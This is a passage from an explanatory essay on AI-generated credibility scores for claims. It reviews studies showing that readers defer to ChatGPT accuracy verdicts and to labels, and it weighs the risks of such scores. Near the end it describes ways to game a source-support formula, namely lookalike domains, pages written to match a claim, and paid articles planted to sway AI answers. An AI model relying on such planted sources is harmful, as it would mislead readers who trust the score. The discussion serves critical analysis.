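A quality score is meant to help readers decide which claims to believe, but readers may simply believe the score. Claims would then borrow credibility from the score instead of from the assistant's prose. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) examined this possibility in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asking 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political news headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw labels from Ground News, a company that classifies the political leaning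 of news outlets, and a third saw those labels reversed. A control group saw no verdicts or labels.

People's ratings closely followed ChatGPT's, which had fairly similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives. By contrast, people mostly accepted the Ground News labels when a headline matched their own politics and discounted them when it didn't. Likes and shares made no measurable difference. Hoq and colleagues see a chance to reduce partisan bias but also a risk that people will stop thinking critically about the news.

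The evidence that AI outranks institutions is weaker than the title suggests. Ground News labels describe political leaning, while ChatGPT gave a verdict on accuracy, so people would naturally follow ChatGPT more closely when rating accuracy. On average, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did. The headlines ChatGPT called inaccurate may also have sounded less plausible to begin with, which would explain part of the match between its verdicts and people's ratings.

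Most importantly, the researchers reversed the labels from Ground News but not those from ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how far people would follow a wrong AI rating. The earlier research gives some cause for concern, since it found that AI fact-checks didn't improve people's judgment of headlines.

A label can also reduce people's sense that something is wrong. In the experiment on fallacious comments, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their judgments. Participants who saw no label were slightly less confident about fallacious comments (3.79 out of 5) than about sound ones (3.90). Those who saw a label naming the author as a human, an AI or both showed no reliable drop. The difference is tiny, and the labels identified authorship rather than quality, but the result fits the idea that readers partly rely on labels in place of their own judgment.

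If people defer to a score, its mistakes matter more than an ordinary publisher's, because one formula would apply to every answer. Someone also has to decide which sites count as reputable. The same problem would arise if Google ranked cited sources by authority, a suggestion the ADM+S Centre reports. Zhang and colleagues warn that their measure favors knowledge with many written sources online. A remedy known mainly through oral tradition, or a new scientific result, could score as badly as a made-up claim, and readers might take "unverified" to mean "untrue". Letting a model judge its sources would not easily solve this, since asking models to rate outlets before answering improved their use of sources only modestly.

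A trusted score would also give people a new reason to plant claims. Zhang and colleagues identified several ways to cheat their formula, including fake domains that resemble reputable ones and pages written to match a claim. The companies that publish thousands of paid articles to influence AI answers could use the same methods to seek high support scores, which would make their clients appear verified as well as recommended.

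Readers can question a score more easily if they can see what produced it. The panel in the trial listed its sources by name, and an interface could also show a short excerpt under each one. For the Earl Grey claim, readers who saw only "Support: 31 out of 100" might think the remedy had some evidence behind it. If they could also see that the sources were three blogs repeating the same story about one person's brother, they would have a good reason to ignore the score.
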